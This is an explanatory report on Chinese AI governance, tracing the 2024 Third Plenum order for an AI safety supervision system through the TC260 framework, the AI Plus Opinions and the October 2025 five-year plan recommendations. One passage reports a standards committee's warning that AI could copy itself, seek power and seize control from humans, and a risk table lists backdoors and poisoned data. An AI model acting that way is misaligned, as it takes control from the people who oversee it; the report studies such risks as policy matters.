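# AI governance in the October 2025 Fourth Plenum recommendations for China's 15th Five-Year Plan

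## How a Party plenum text becomes a five-year plan

The Chinese Communist Party sets the direction of China's economic and social policy, and the state turns that direction into plans, laws and regulations. In October 2025 the Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the country's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The committee called for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in every sector and devoted one sentence to AI governance. Fifteen months earlier it had ordered a more specific measure, an "AI safety supervision system" (人工智能安全监管制度), but the 2025 text does not repeat the phrase. Perhaps the Party had lost interest in the idea, folded it into its plans for development, or left other bodies to carry it out. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what such texts normally contain and how the Party's drafters use words.

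A Party congress elects the Central Committee every five years. The current committee, the 20th, has 205 full members and 171 alternates. A plenum is a full meeting of the committee, usually held once a year, and the numbering restarts with each new committee. The Political Bureau, a group of about two dozen leaders, prepares the texts and presides. The Third Plenum met in July 2024 and adopted a reform document, the 2024 Decision ("Resolution" in the official English). The Fourth met from 20 to 23 October 2025 and adopted the Recommendations (建议), according to Xinhua's *CPC plenum concludes, adopting recommendations for China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2025). It was attended by 168 full members and 147 alternates, the lowest relative turnout since 1976 according to the Egmont Institute's *The (In)Auspicious Number Four*. The Recommendations are the Party's guidance for writing the five-year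 plan, which did not yet exist in October 2025, although the think tank describes the plan itself as adopted at that meeting.

### From the Recommendations to local plans

For decades, the process of turning Party guidance into a plan was a matter of custom. The National Development Planning Law codified it on 12 March 2026, the same day the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, approved the 15th plan, as reported in Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). The table follows the law's final text, which Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026) presents alongside three earlier drafts.

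| Text | Who adopts it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations (建议) | The Party's Central Committee, at a plenum | A Party document, not a law; the State Council must draft the plan on its basis |
| Outline (规划纲要), the five-year plan itself | The NPC, on a draft from the State Council | Directs government at every level; changes need the approval of the NPC's Standing Committee |
| National plans for single fields, regions and land use | The State Council (China's cabinet) or its ministries | Must follow the Outline |
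| Provincial and local outlines | The people's congress at the same level | Must fit the plan of the level above |

The Party leadership stays involved after it issues its guidance in October. The National Development and Reform Commission, the State Council's planning ministry, writes the draft Outline with other departments, and the Party leadership reviews it before it goes to the National People's Congress (NPC). If the State Council later wants to change the plan, it needs the leadership's consent before asking the NPC to approve the change. In *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, the official explanation of the draft National Development Planning Law, Li Hongzhong (李鸿忠, 2026) said one purpose of the law is to ensure that the Party's positions become the will of the state through legal procedures.

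After the NPC's vote, the planning ministry drafts implementation opinions, and each ministry and locality uses these and the Outline to set its own tasks. Provinces send their draft outlines to the planning ministry for alignment before their own congresses vote. The law gives officials reasons to comply. Central funds go first to the Outline's major tasks and projects, and superiors use progress on the plan as an important reference when judging how well departments and localities have done their duty. Officials who abuse their powers or neglect their duties in planning work face legal liability.

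None of the law's 38 articles penalizes a firm for ignoring the plan. A sentence about AI in the Outline can therefore influence ministries, budgets and local governments, but an AI developer has no enforceable duty until a legislature or regulator writes one into a law or rule. Even within government, plans are carried out imperfectly. In an April 2025 speech to legislators, printed in the NPC's gazette, Zheng Shanjie, head of the planning ministry, acknowledged that plan targets and policy tools had not always matched. Zhou Guangquan, a senior NPC lawmaker, expects the new law to curb arbitrary local deviations, according to the analysis *Two Sessions*.

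The planning law also shows how a plenum's exact wording can enter legislation. Article 1 of the September 2025 draft said the state would "give play to" (发挥) the guiding role of national plans, using the same verb as the 2022 Party congress. The Fourth Plenum then used "strengthen" (强化). By December, legislators had put the new verb into the draft, along with the plenum's sixteen-character description of the planning system. Wording that looks ceremonial to an outsider can become law within months, which is a fair reason to take a missing phrase seriously.

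### A list of reforms and a list of tasks

The 2024 Decision and the 2025 Recommendations come from the same committee. The Party group of the NPC's Standing Committee called the Decision a "programmatic document" (纲领性文件), and Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, used the same term for the Recommendations in a speech reprinted in an official study reader, *2026年两委机关理论学习摘编* (2026). Neither document outranks the other, and the Recommendations do not repeal the Decision, but the two have different purposes.

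A Third Plenum decision of this kind lists institutions to reform or build. Xi (2024), in *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, told the plenum that the drafters had put institutional reform first, and argued for "filling institutional gaps in new areas". The text has 60 subsections, and the Party wants the reforms complete by 2029, the 80th anniversary of the People's Republic. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) reports that Xi had also told the drafters to leave out general reform measures, "developmental measures" and reforms already under way, but adds that they did not always do so. For instance, the Decision includes the revision of the law on legislative oversight, although a draft was already before the legislature.

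So when an institution appears in the Decision, that is strong evidence, though not conclusive given those exceptions, that the leadership thought it missing or inadequate. The Decision does not settle who will build the institution or how. NPC Observer counted seven laws that the Decision names for enactment or amendment, none of them about AI. For most other measures, it expected the NPC either to pass general provisions and let other bodies fill in the details, or to play no part. An item in the Decision can therefore become a law, a ministry's regulation or a pilot scheme.

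Five-year recommendations set goals and tasks, mostly in general terms, for industry, science, consumption, trade, welfare, security and many other areas. Xi (2025), in *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party*, said that the objectives were mainly qualitative and that the drafters had left the necessary numbers and some specific arrangements for the Outline. A detail missing from the October 2025 text could therefore simply have been left for the Outline, due in March 2026.

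The difference in genre only partly explains the silence on an AI safety supervision system, however. The CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025) does call for other new institutions, including a national macro balance sheet, an immigration system for highly skilled personnel, and mechanisms for sharing risk in industries of the future. An AI safety supervision system would have fit among them. But the 2029 deadline falls within the new plan period, so the drafters may have seen no need to repeat an order that was still in effect.

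### How the Recommendations came about

Most of what is public about the drafting comes from Xi's explanation to the plenum. In January 2025 the Political Bureau decided on the topic and set up a drafting group headed by Xi. His deputies were Li Qiang, the premier, and three other members of the Political Bureau's Standing Committee, Wang Huning, Cai Qi and Ding Xuexiang. The group first met on 11 February. Later that month six teams visited 12 provincial-level regions, while Party and state departments studied 35 assigned topics. Xi chaired a meeting of provincial leaders in Shanghai on 30 April, and Li Qiang then held separate sessions with economists, scientists and grassroots representatives. An online consultation drew more than three million comments, which officials condensed into about 1,500 suggestions.

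On 4 August the leadership circulated a draft to selected Party members, including retired senior officials, and heard from the minor parties and the national business federation. The drafters made 218 changes in response to 452 opinions and suggestions. Before the text reached the plenum, the Political Bureau's Standing Committee met three times to discuss successive drafts, and the full Bureau met twice. The 14th plan followed a similar procedure. Xi had also led the equivalent group for that plan, which first met on 13 April 2020, as he told that year's plenum in *关于《中共中央关于制定国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和二〇三五年远景目标的建议》的说明*.

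None of this shows who argued for which sentence. Xi gave the number of changes without listing them and did not mention AI in the explanation, so it is impossible to tell whether an earlier draft contained the supervision system. Xi's earlier explanation shows that he, Wang, Cai and Ding had also led the drafting of the 2024 Decision, so they almost certainly knew what they had ordered the year before. A simple oversight is therefore unlikely, but the reason for the omission remains unknown.

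### Safety, supervision and the verbs around them

The Party produces the official English versions of these texts. A copy of Xi's 2024 explanation on a Beijing government website, for example, credits the Institute of Party History and Literature, a Party body. The translations are careful and usually fluent, but their fluency hides repetitions and distinctions in the Chinese that matter to close readers.

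The word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". It appears four times in one sentence of the Chinese text of Xi's 2025 explanation, *关于《中共中央关于制定国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划的建议》的说明*. The official English translation uses "national security" for the first three and "public safety" for the fourth. Context shows which English word fits there, but it often doesn't when the subject is AI. "AI safety" suggests preventing accidents and uncontrolled behaviour, while "AI security" suggests protecting against hostile attacks or threats to the state, and a Chinese drafter can mean all of these at once.

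Three further words describe degrees of control. Supervision (监管, *jianguan*) means oversight of firms and products by a regulator with enforcement powers. Governance (治理, *zhili*) is much broader and covers laws, policy, standards, ethics and self-regulation; Xi applies the term to the economy, public safety, society and the armed forces. Management (管理, *guanli*) is the ordinary word for administration. Although it sounds mild in English, Chinese regulators use it in the titles of rules that impose binding duties, so the label alone is a poor guide to how strict a measure is.

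The parallel texts printed by NPC Observer show that a translator's choice of words can change what English readers understand. In the 2024 Decision, *jianguan* is translated as "regulation" in the passage on finance but as "oversight" in the passage on private enterprise, where the Party promises to "strengthen ongoing and ex post oversight". A later passage, on people's congresses, also has "oversight", but there the Chinese is a different word, *jiandu* (监督), and refers to legislatures checking the government. Someone with only the English would reasonably take this for the same kind of oversight that officials exercise over companies. The Chinese name for the AI safety supervision system contains both *anquan* and *jianguan*, so "AI security oversight system" would also be a defensible translation, and would give a rather different impression of what the Party had ordered.

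The verbs indicate whether something already exists. "Establish" (建立) normally introduces an institution that the Party considers absent. "Improve" (完善, or its near-synonym 健全) implies that something exists but needs work, and "strengthen" (加强) means doing more of an existing activity. Translation into English also blurs these distinctions. In the sentence from Xi's explanation, 健全 and 完善 are both translated as "improving", while 加强, applied to the state's capacity for national security, is translated as "building up", which could be read as starting something new.

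The convention is useful if it isn't applied too rigidly. In the Decision, the Party set out to "establish" a system for reporting on enforcement of the constitution, although an office under the NPC's Standing Committee had already published one such report, for 2023. NPC Observer took this to mean that the reports might become regular and more formal. Here, "establish" meant turning an existing practice into an institution.

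### The AI rules already in force by 2024

The same caution applies to AI, because by July 2024 China already had binding rules for parts of it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had issued the main ones jointly with other agencies, each with "management" in its Chinese title. Since March 2022, operators of recommendation algorithms able to shape public opinion or mobilise people have had to file details of those algorithms with the regulator. Rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, added a duty to label realistic synthetic media. Under the interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers must use lawful sources for training data and are responsible for what their services produce. They must keep output in line with "core socialist values" and free of content that the state prohibits, such as calls to subvert state power.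 Providers of services with influence over public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public.

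## The July 2024 order to establish an AI safety supervision system

The regulators who wrote these rules worried mainly about content. Before launching a public chatbot, a developer must give them access to the model, test it against a bank of questions and win approval from provincial and national officials. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, likens the process to licensing in *AI Safety in China* (2025). It says the questions cover breaches of core socialist values, discrimination and commercial violations. By August 2024 the internet regulator had registered more than 190 generative AI models, according to Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024). When the leadership ordered an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, it presumably wanted something this process did not provide, or at least a firmer basis for the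 process.

### Four clauses in four chapters

The *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2024), the official English version of the 2024 Decision, mentions AI four times. *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a post by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, prints all four clauses beside the Chinese, so readers can compare the verbs.

| Item | Chapter | What the Party promised | Verb |
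|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | III, economic development | Better policy and governance systems for strategic industries such as AI, aerospace and biomedicine | improve (完善) |
| 28 | VII, opening up | More multilateral platforms for Belt and Road cooperation in AI and other fields | strengthen (加强) |
| 40 | X, culture | Better mechanisms for developing and managing generative AI | improve (完善) |
| 51 | XIII, national security | A system for supervising AI safety | establish (建立) |

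Item 8 contains the word "governance", but it refers to systems for promoting the industries. Item 28, on China's overseas infrastructure and investment programme, lists AI as a field of cooperation alongside energy, taxation and disaster mitigation. Item 40 is about control of the internet. Its neighbouring clauses deal with online public opinion, the "law-based governance of cyberspace" and the protection of minors, so the existing rules on chatbots and synthetic media belong here.

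Of the four items, only item 51 orders a new institution, the AI safety supervision system. Everything else in the item is to be improved, refined or strengthened. It begins with emergency response and disaster relief, then covers workplace safety, food and drug safety, and biosafety and biosecurity. Its last sentence covers cybersecurity and AI together.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded from this position that the Party had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or health emergencies (*China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, 2024). He was also confident that the clause did not concern the content AI generates, which the Decision covers in item 40. The second conclusion is safer, because item 40 would otherwise be redundant. The first is likely, but the drafters put AI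 in the same sentence as cybersecurity, and they may have been thinking of hacked or manipulated systems as much as of systems that escape human control.

The neighbouring clauses also suggest what supervision might involve. The Party wants investigators to trace liability after workplace accidents. It also wants a clearer division of responsibility for food and drugs, and monitoring and early warning for biological risks. A regulator could apply any of these methods to AI developers, but the order does not specify which.

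Item 14, in the chapter on innovation, calls for systems to monitor, warn of and respond to risks to "science and technology security". It doesn't mention AI, and in the same sentence the Party promises self-sufficiency in scientific infrastructure, so the main concern is probably that other countries will cut off China's access to technology. Later in the item, the Party comes closer to AI governance when it promises to strengthen the governance of science and technology ethics (加强科技伦理治理), which the official English translation reduces to ensuring "that ethical standards are adhered to".

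Translation also affected how foreigners understood item 51. The official English version reads "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", while Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum’s Resolution on Reforms* (2024), a first-day summary, has "AI security supervision system". Concordia AI pointed out that the Party's translators chose "safety" here but had used "security" in some earlier documents, which is only a hint about the intended meaning. Scott Singer, in a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), went further than the Chinese supports when he wrote that the Decision underscored the need for a regulatory body. The word 制度 (*zhidu*) means a system of rules or an institutional arrangement, which existing agencies could run without a new body.

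### How officials explained the order

The Decision gives no reasons for the clause, but the Party gave some in a study guide for its members. Interpret: China, a translation project at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, has published an English version titled *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. The guide is an official text, though sources differ on who produced it. Singer names Xi and three top advisers as its editors, while the translators credit teams at two publishing houses, one under the Party's Propaganda Department and the other under its Organization Department.

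Question 97 asks why China needs to establish the system, and the compilers give three reasons. The first is the speed of progress in large models and generative AI. They name four risks:

- changes in the structure of employment
- shocks to law and social ethics
- violations of personal privacy
- challenges to the norms of international relations

They add that AI could affect government management, economic security and social stability, and that stronger supervision should prevent harm. They also mention risks that are hard to foresee and possible "loopholes or blind spots" in each disruptive innovation. They do not mention AI that escapes human control or the use of AI to make weapons.

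The second reason concerns growth. The compilers describe AI as an important engine of high-quality development, but they want China to learn from past cases of "development first, governance later" and to give up "extensive growth at the expense of safety". They propose "development and governance at the same time" (边发展、边治理). Concordia AI fairly summarises this as a rule that development must not sacrifice safety, but the compilers did not put safety first. "Extensive growth" (粗放增长) is the Party's term for crude, wasteful expansion, the opposite of high-quality growth, so they are rejecting a bad form of growth. They treat supervision as a condition of good growth and do not consider what a regulator should do if a safe release would also be much slower.

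The compilers' third reason for the order is foreign policy. They cite American AI standards, European regulation and Britain's 2023 AI safety summit as evidence that every country takes the subject seriously, and they want China to help lead the global effort. They also object to "walled gardens" in AI (小院高墙, literally "small yard, high wall"), a phrase Chinese officials use for American technology restrictions.

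An opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, emphasised different dangers and came much closer to Western discussions of AI safety. Sheehan reports that it called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable.

Zhuang Rongwen, head of the Cyberspace Administration, gave Xinhua his own account on 12 August. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he first discussed the development of China's own large models and computing power, then the spread of applications, and third, safety, in the form of standards for testing and emergency response. The misuses he listed were leaks of personal information, fabricated information and violations of intellectual property, all of which his agency was already policing. Within weeks of the plenum, the Party's publishers,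 its newspaper and its internet regulator had each described a different set of risks. If Zhuang's agency ended up running the new system, it might well look like an extension of the agency's existing policing.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The first detailed document to follow was the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) published on 9 September 2024. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration and turns cybersecurity policy into technical standards for industry, according to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and politics. The group presented the Framework as a first answer to what the plenum's system would look like. That is plausible, but TC260 did not make the connection itself. It wrote in the preamble that the Framework was meant to implement the Global AI Governance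 Initiative, a statement of principles that Xi had launched in October 2023.

TC260 divided the risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use.

| Type | Group | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Opaque reasoning, bias, false output, adversarial attacks |
| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection, poisoned training data, leaks |
| Inherent | AI systems | Backdoors, attacks on computing infrastructure, foreign export restrictions |
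| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content, leaked work secrets, automated cyberattacks |
| Application | Real world | Failures in energy or transport, crime, help with making weapons of mass destruction |
| Application | Cognitive | "Information cocoons", propaganda |
| Application | Ethical | Discrimination, disruption of the social order, loss of human control |

In this list, the word *anquan* covers a wide range of "safety risks", including a chatbot's factual errors, another country's controls on chip exports and an AI takeover. A ministry could address almost any of them and say it was working on AI safety.

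In the last entry, on loss of control, TC260 warned that AI might in future acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. This is a remarkable warning from a Chinese standards committee, given how much of the earlier regulation concerned content. But the committee offered little to prevent such an outcome, recommending only two technical measures for the whole group of ethical risks. One is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination. The other is to equip AI in government, critical infrastructure and public safety with emergency controls. These controls might help against a system that resists its operators, but they would do nothing about systems in other sectors.

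Concordia AI likewise found that the technical measures largely lacked provisions for the most extreme risks. The Framework is more specific about weapons. It recommends that developers keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training sets, and that providers improve their ability to trace how customers use their systems.

A separate chapter on governance comes closest to a design for supervision. TC260 proposed grading AI systems by risk and registering those whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", for which it gave no figure, along with those used in particular industries. Registered systems would need safety protections from design to maintenance. The committee also called for developers and providers to share information about incidents, and for emergency plans and drills.

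Such a system could be looser than the existing one. DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) interpreted the proposal to mean that only systems above the threshold or in listed sectors would need official approval before release, whereas it described current practice as requiring approval for all AI systems. That overstated the current requirement, since the 2023 measures exempt systems not offered to the public. But as the paper recognized, supervision based on capability might relieve many small chatbot providers while adding duties for the strongest models.

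None of this was binding. Concordia AI notes that the Framework is not even a formal standard, and the China Media Project called it a roadmap, "or even a wishlist", for how the authorities wanted industry to think. One of the Framework's stated principles is to prioritise the innovative development of AI.

Binding rules did not guarantee compliance either. The China Media Project found that companies had not uniformly marked AI-generated video, which the deep synthesis rules require, and that some large companies removed the watermark for paying subscribers. The agency enforced its rules on political content much more tightly, so it could evidently supervise AI developers closely when it wanted to. Sheehan spoke to entrepreneurs in Shanghai in July 2024 and told Alex Colville, in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024), that officials were still constantly testing models and adjusting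 what counted as unacceptable.

In January 2025, TC260 published a draft list of possible standards, including some on loss of control and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Version 2.0 of the Framework followed in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) interprets this version as showing growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

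China also gained new AI safety organisations, but not a national regulator. The Beijing city government set up an institute for AI safety and governance on 3 September 2024. Shanghai had opened a similar laboratory on 8 July, ten days before the Central Committee adopted the Decision, so it can hardly have been a response. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that a later body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, gave a platform to experts who appeared genuinely worried about catastrophic risks. It thought the association might be influencing the leadership and helping to prepare for regulation.

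### One clause among 300 reforms

Specialists in Chinese AI policy soon called the July 2024 clause important. In a social media post quoted by Bit Wise, Sheehan described it as the clearest indication yet that concerns about AI safety had reached the top of the Party, and added "Big deal, imho". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, in *AI Policy in China*, ranked it among the strongest public signals of such concern. The China Media Project wrote that AI safety had "moved rapidly up the Party's agenda".

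Their case rests partly on earlier events. In 2021 Gao Wen, the only scientist to have led a Political Bureau study session on AI, co-wrote a paper on the dangers of a system that improves itself beyond human abilities. That year an expert committee of the science ministry also included human control of AI among its ethical norms, but the norms were not legally binding and came from a single ministry.

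After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, more of China's leading scientists warned about the dangers of AI. The most prominent was Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, who joined Western colleagues in warning that unchecked AI could lead to human extinction. In October 2023, Xi included the principle of human control in his Global AI Governance Initiative. Weeks later, at the British summit, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI.

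Sheehan acknowledges that China had other reasons to sign at Bletchley, above all to keep its seat in international negotiations. A reform order addressed to the Party's own officials is better evidence of concern about AI safety, although the study guide's third reason shows that diplomacy still mattered. Sheehan told Colville that no document of comparable rank had previously referred to AI safety in the sense of public safety. He thought the leadership no longer saw AI governance as a matter of managing public opinion that it could leave to the internet regulator.

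Other commentators on the plenum paid little attention to the safety clause. Bit Wise counted some 300 reform measures and observed that AI was "not a central focus". Bloomberg's summary included the clause as one bullet point among many. Carraway, in *Tech Policy in China’s Third Plenum* in *The Diplomat*, found the results "largely underwhelming" and saw no notable departures from existing policy. He discussed AI but not the safety clause. The omission may mean little, because he describes the text as a brief communiqué and so may not have been writing about the 60-item Decision.

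Other readers thought the plenum was about speeding up technological progress. The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) portrays Xi as frustrated with the slow pace of Chinese innovation and using the meeting to push for breakthroughs. This is compatible with a real concern for safety. Sheehan cites a common phrase among Chinese policy advisers, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and expected work on safety to grow alongside the effort to catch up with the United States.

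Most reforms in the Decision get only a few words, so the AI safety clause's place among so many others is weak evidence that it is unimportant. Even food and drug safety, which Chinese leaders consider important, gets less than a sentence. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, raises a stronger objection, having found that the Decision mainly reinforced existing strategy but that its section on national security had no counterpart in the equivalent 2013 document. AI safety may therefore have been included partly because the Party was treating more and more subjects as security matters, and not only because its leaders had come to fear the technology.

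The order's lack of detail is a more serious problem. It could cover food safety in half a sentence because laws and inspectors were already in place. For AI, the Party left open which risks the system should cover, who would run it and whether developers would face penalties, and the official explanations did not settle these points. The wording and position of item 51 are good evidence that the leadership wanted supervision that went beyond content control, but much weaker evidence that it wanted strict rules for the most powerful models. In early 2025, Concordia AI was certain that the government would carry out the order, but could not yet tell whether it would do so through a national AI law, new institutions or more technical standards.

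## The August 2025 AI Plus policy and its safety clauses

Thirteen months after the Third Plenum, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the AI Plus Opinions, a major document that set out a programme for spreading AI. The Opinions, which appear in English as *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), do not mention an AI safety supervision system. The State Council approved them on 31 July 2025, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, and published them on 26 August. The Fourth Plenum took up the programme that October, and the Outline gives it its own box.

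Sheehan's *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* ranks the Opinions below the 2017 national AI plan and the 2023 rules on generative AI, but above many other regulations and standards. Sheehan also reports that the planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), wrote the Opinions. The NDRC also drafts the five-year plan, which incorporated the AI programme.

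"AI Plus" means AI plus a given sector, such as manufacturing or health care, and echoes the Internet Plus campaign of 2015. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* notes that AI was only the eleventh sub-item on that campaign's list. Internet Plus connected customers with existing restaurants and taxis, while the government hopes AI Plus will change how people do the work itself. The phrase entered the premier's annual work report in 2024, according to China Media Group and Alibaba Cloud, but until August 2025 it was mostly a slogan for rallying officials.

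### Six areas of action and eight supports

The Opinions have 14 numbered items. Six are areas in which the State Council wants more AI:

- science and technology, including large models for research and new methods for philosophy and the social sciences
- industry, from product design to farm drones
- consumption, including connected cars, AI phones and companionship apps
- people's livelihoods, including AI teachers, health assistants and help with diagnosis
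- governance, including city management, disaster warning and policing
- global cooperation, including open-source technology and help for developing countries

The other eight are supports: better models, data, computing power, conditions for applications, open-source software, skilled people, policy and law, and safety, which is the last of the 14 items. For example, universities may count open-source contributions towards a student's course credits. The supports also include a promise to improve the rules for tolerating trial and error in AI applications, which gives officials room to experiment.

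Sheehan noticed that the drafters did not mention artificial general intelligence and paid relatively little attention to the most advanced models. They were interested in what AI at roughly its current level could do for the economy. This focus matters for the safety clauses because the risks of an AI hospital assistant differ from those of a system far more capable than any in use.

### The 70% and 90% targets

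The State Council aims for the "application penetration rate" (应用普及率) of "new-generation intelligent terminals, intelligent agents and other applications" to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Intelligent terminals are devices such as connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home equipment and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. By 2035, the State Council aims for China to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society", but it gives no figure for this goal.

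The standard English translation comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and differs from the Chinese text in two small ways. It uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, which could suggest two different measures, but the Chinese text uses the same term for both. It also omits the words "and other applications", which Geopolitechs keeps. Those words make the target's list of products open-ended, so an official could count almost anything that uses AI.

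It is also unclear what the percentages are percentages of. The readings so far include:

- 70% of people in China (Geopolitechs)
- the penetration rate of "AI technology" in general (Beijing Review's *China's AI blueprint* (2025))
- 90% of "wide swaths" of the economy (Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*)

Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese specialists in law or policy, whether the rates applied to the six areas or to the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most added that the text was unclear. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, also found no guidance on how to measure the rates.

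Chinese statisticians use the same word, 普及率, for the share of the population that is online, which supports reading the target as a share of people. If that is right, ordinary phone upgrades might take China much of the way. If the target means that most businesses must build AI into their work, it is extremely demanding, and Sheehan called the figures "borderline impossible". The industry newspaper China Electronics News (2025) described the 70% as an optimistic estimate (乐观估计), although the State Council had presented it as a goal.

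### The safety clauses

References to safety are scattered through the Opinions. "Safe and controllable" (安全可控) is the last of five opening principles. On governance, the State Council wants government offices to adopt AI in a "safe, steady, and orderly" way. A longer passage there has "safety governance" in its heading but is mostly about using AI for workplace inspections, disaster prediction and policing. It also mentions a public safety system that would cover people, "digital humans" and robots, but sets no rules for the latter two. On livelihoods, the State Council directs officials to assess the risk that AI applications pose to employment. The Opinions were the highest-level Chinese document Sheehan had seen address that risk directly.

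The main commitments are in items 13 and 14. In item 13 the State Council promises to improve AI laws, regulations and ethical guidelines and to advance legislation on the "healthy development" of AI, but it does not name a law. It also promises to "optimise" (优化) the system of security assessments and filings for public chatbots. That could mean stricter or lighter procedures, but lighter ones seem more likely because, as Sheehan recounts, the Cyberspace Administration had been moving since 2024 from something close to licensing towards simpler registration.

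Item 14 covers the safety of algorithms, data, infrastructure and applications. It names three sources of risk: models whose reasoning nobody can inspect, false output, and discrimination by algorithms. The list is open-ended, but it does not include loss of control or help with making weapons, which TC260 had included in its Framework a year earlier. The State Council wants systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. It expects to get them through "government guidance" and "industry self-discipline", with an "inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) approach graded by risk.

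The word for supervision, *jianguan* (监管), occurs four times in the Chinese text. The State Council applies it to public tenders, workplace safety, AI-assisted law enforcement, and the risks of state investment in AI companies, but never to AI systems or their developers. Readers of the CSET translation could easily miss this, because it titles item 13 "Strengthen policy and regulatory assurance", where the Chinese refers to laws and regulations (法规), and uses "risk management" in the clause on state investment, where the Chinese has *jianguan*.

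Article 3 of the 2023 measures on generative AI provided for "inclusive and prudent" and graded *jianguan* (regulation) of these services. The State Council kept both descriptions in item 14 but notably replaced *jianguan* with "governance".

| | Spread of AI | Safety and governance |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Over 70%, then over 90%, for devices, agents and other applications | None |
| Deadlines | 2027, 2030 and 2035, for the opening goals | None |
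| Body named | The NDRC, as coordinator of the whole programme | No regulator |
| Firms | Encouragement, funding and public procurement | Self-discipline; existing assessments and filings continue |

The contrast is real, but the table can exaggerate it. Most of the deployment tasks, including those for farm robots and AI teachers, have no number or date of their own either. The difference is in the opening goals, the part that officials and journalists repeat. There the State Council included growth, AI in public administration and international cooperation alongside the two percentages, but left out safety.

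The State Council addressed the Opinions to provincial governments and ministries, so none of the clauses creates a duty for an AI developer. It is also hard to tell which government body should build the monitoring and warning systems. The Opinions do not mention the Cyberspace Administration, an obvious candidate. The only ministry they name is the NDRC, which mainly handles planning and investment.

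### Xi's remarks in April 2025

Xi had spoken explicitly about supervising AI four months before the Opinions came out. On 25 April 2025 the Political Bureau held a study session on "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI, its first on the subject since 2018. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that Xi spoke after a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Much of Xi's speech concerned chips, basic software, data, talent and practical uses, but he also said that China must improve its institutions for supervising AI (完善人工智能监管体制机制 in the Chinese readout). He warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for faster work on laws, policies, rules for applications and ethical standards. He also wanted systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response to ensure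 that AI is safe, reliable and controllable.

The Opinions clearly draw on this speech. They repeat, almost word for word, Xi's list of China's advantages (abundant data, a complete industrial system and many uses for AI) and his description of AI as an international public good. Item 14 includes his three systems for monitoring, warning and emergency response. Zhang and Huo (2025) introduced the programme in the *People's Daily* the day after its publication and opened with a line from the same speech. Huo runs a research centre at the NDRC.

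The Opinions, however, contain no counterpart to the sentence in Xi's speech on improving the supervision of AI. They also move "safe, reliable and controllable", which he had given as the purpose of the monitoring systems and new laws, to the item on global cooperation. The State Council asked that domestic AI applications be "compliant, transparent, and trustworthy". The NDRC may have left supervision to the bodies responsible for it, but the Opinions include some of a regulator's tasks without assigning a regulator to perform them or setting any penalty for firms that ignore its warnings.

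The 2024 Decision had said "establish", but in April 2025 Xi said "improve", perhaps because he was counting the existing rules on chatbots and algorithms as a start. If so, by the time the Opinions were written, the leadership may have thought less remained to be built.

### The argument that deployment needs safety

Chinese officials and state researchers deny that there is a trade-off between spreading AI and making it safe. *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern to Promote the Safe and Orderly Development* (2025), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, presents the Opinions as combining "empowerment" with "security". It argues that today's risks belong to a stage in AI's development and that progress in explaining, aligning and testing models will deal with them. It also recommends training models to reflect "core socialist values", so its idea of safety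 includes the content control of earlier years.

Researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a state think tank, describe AI Plus as a flywheel, in which new technology creates uses and those uses prompt further innovation. They want a "safety core" inside it. They argue that false output, bias and contaminated data get worse as AI spreads and have become a serious obstacle to its benefits. In the academy's own tests, language models gave false output more than 10% of the time, and models that also handle images or sound did so more than 30% of the time. A hospital has good reason to hesitate over such a product. If developers made it more accurate, it would be safer and more hospitals would buy it.

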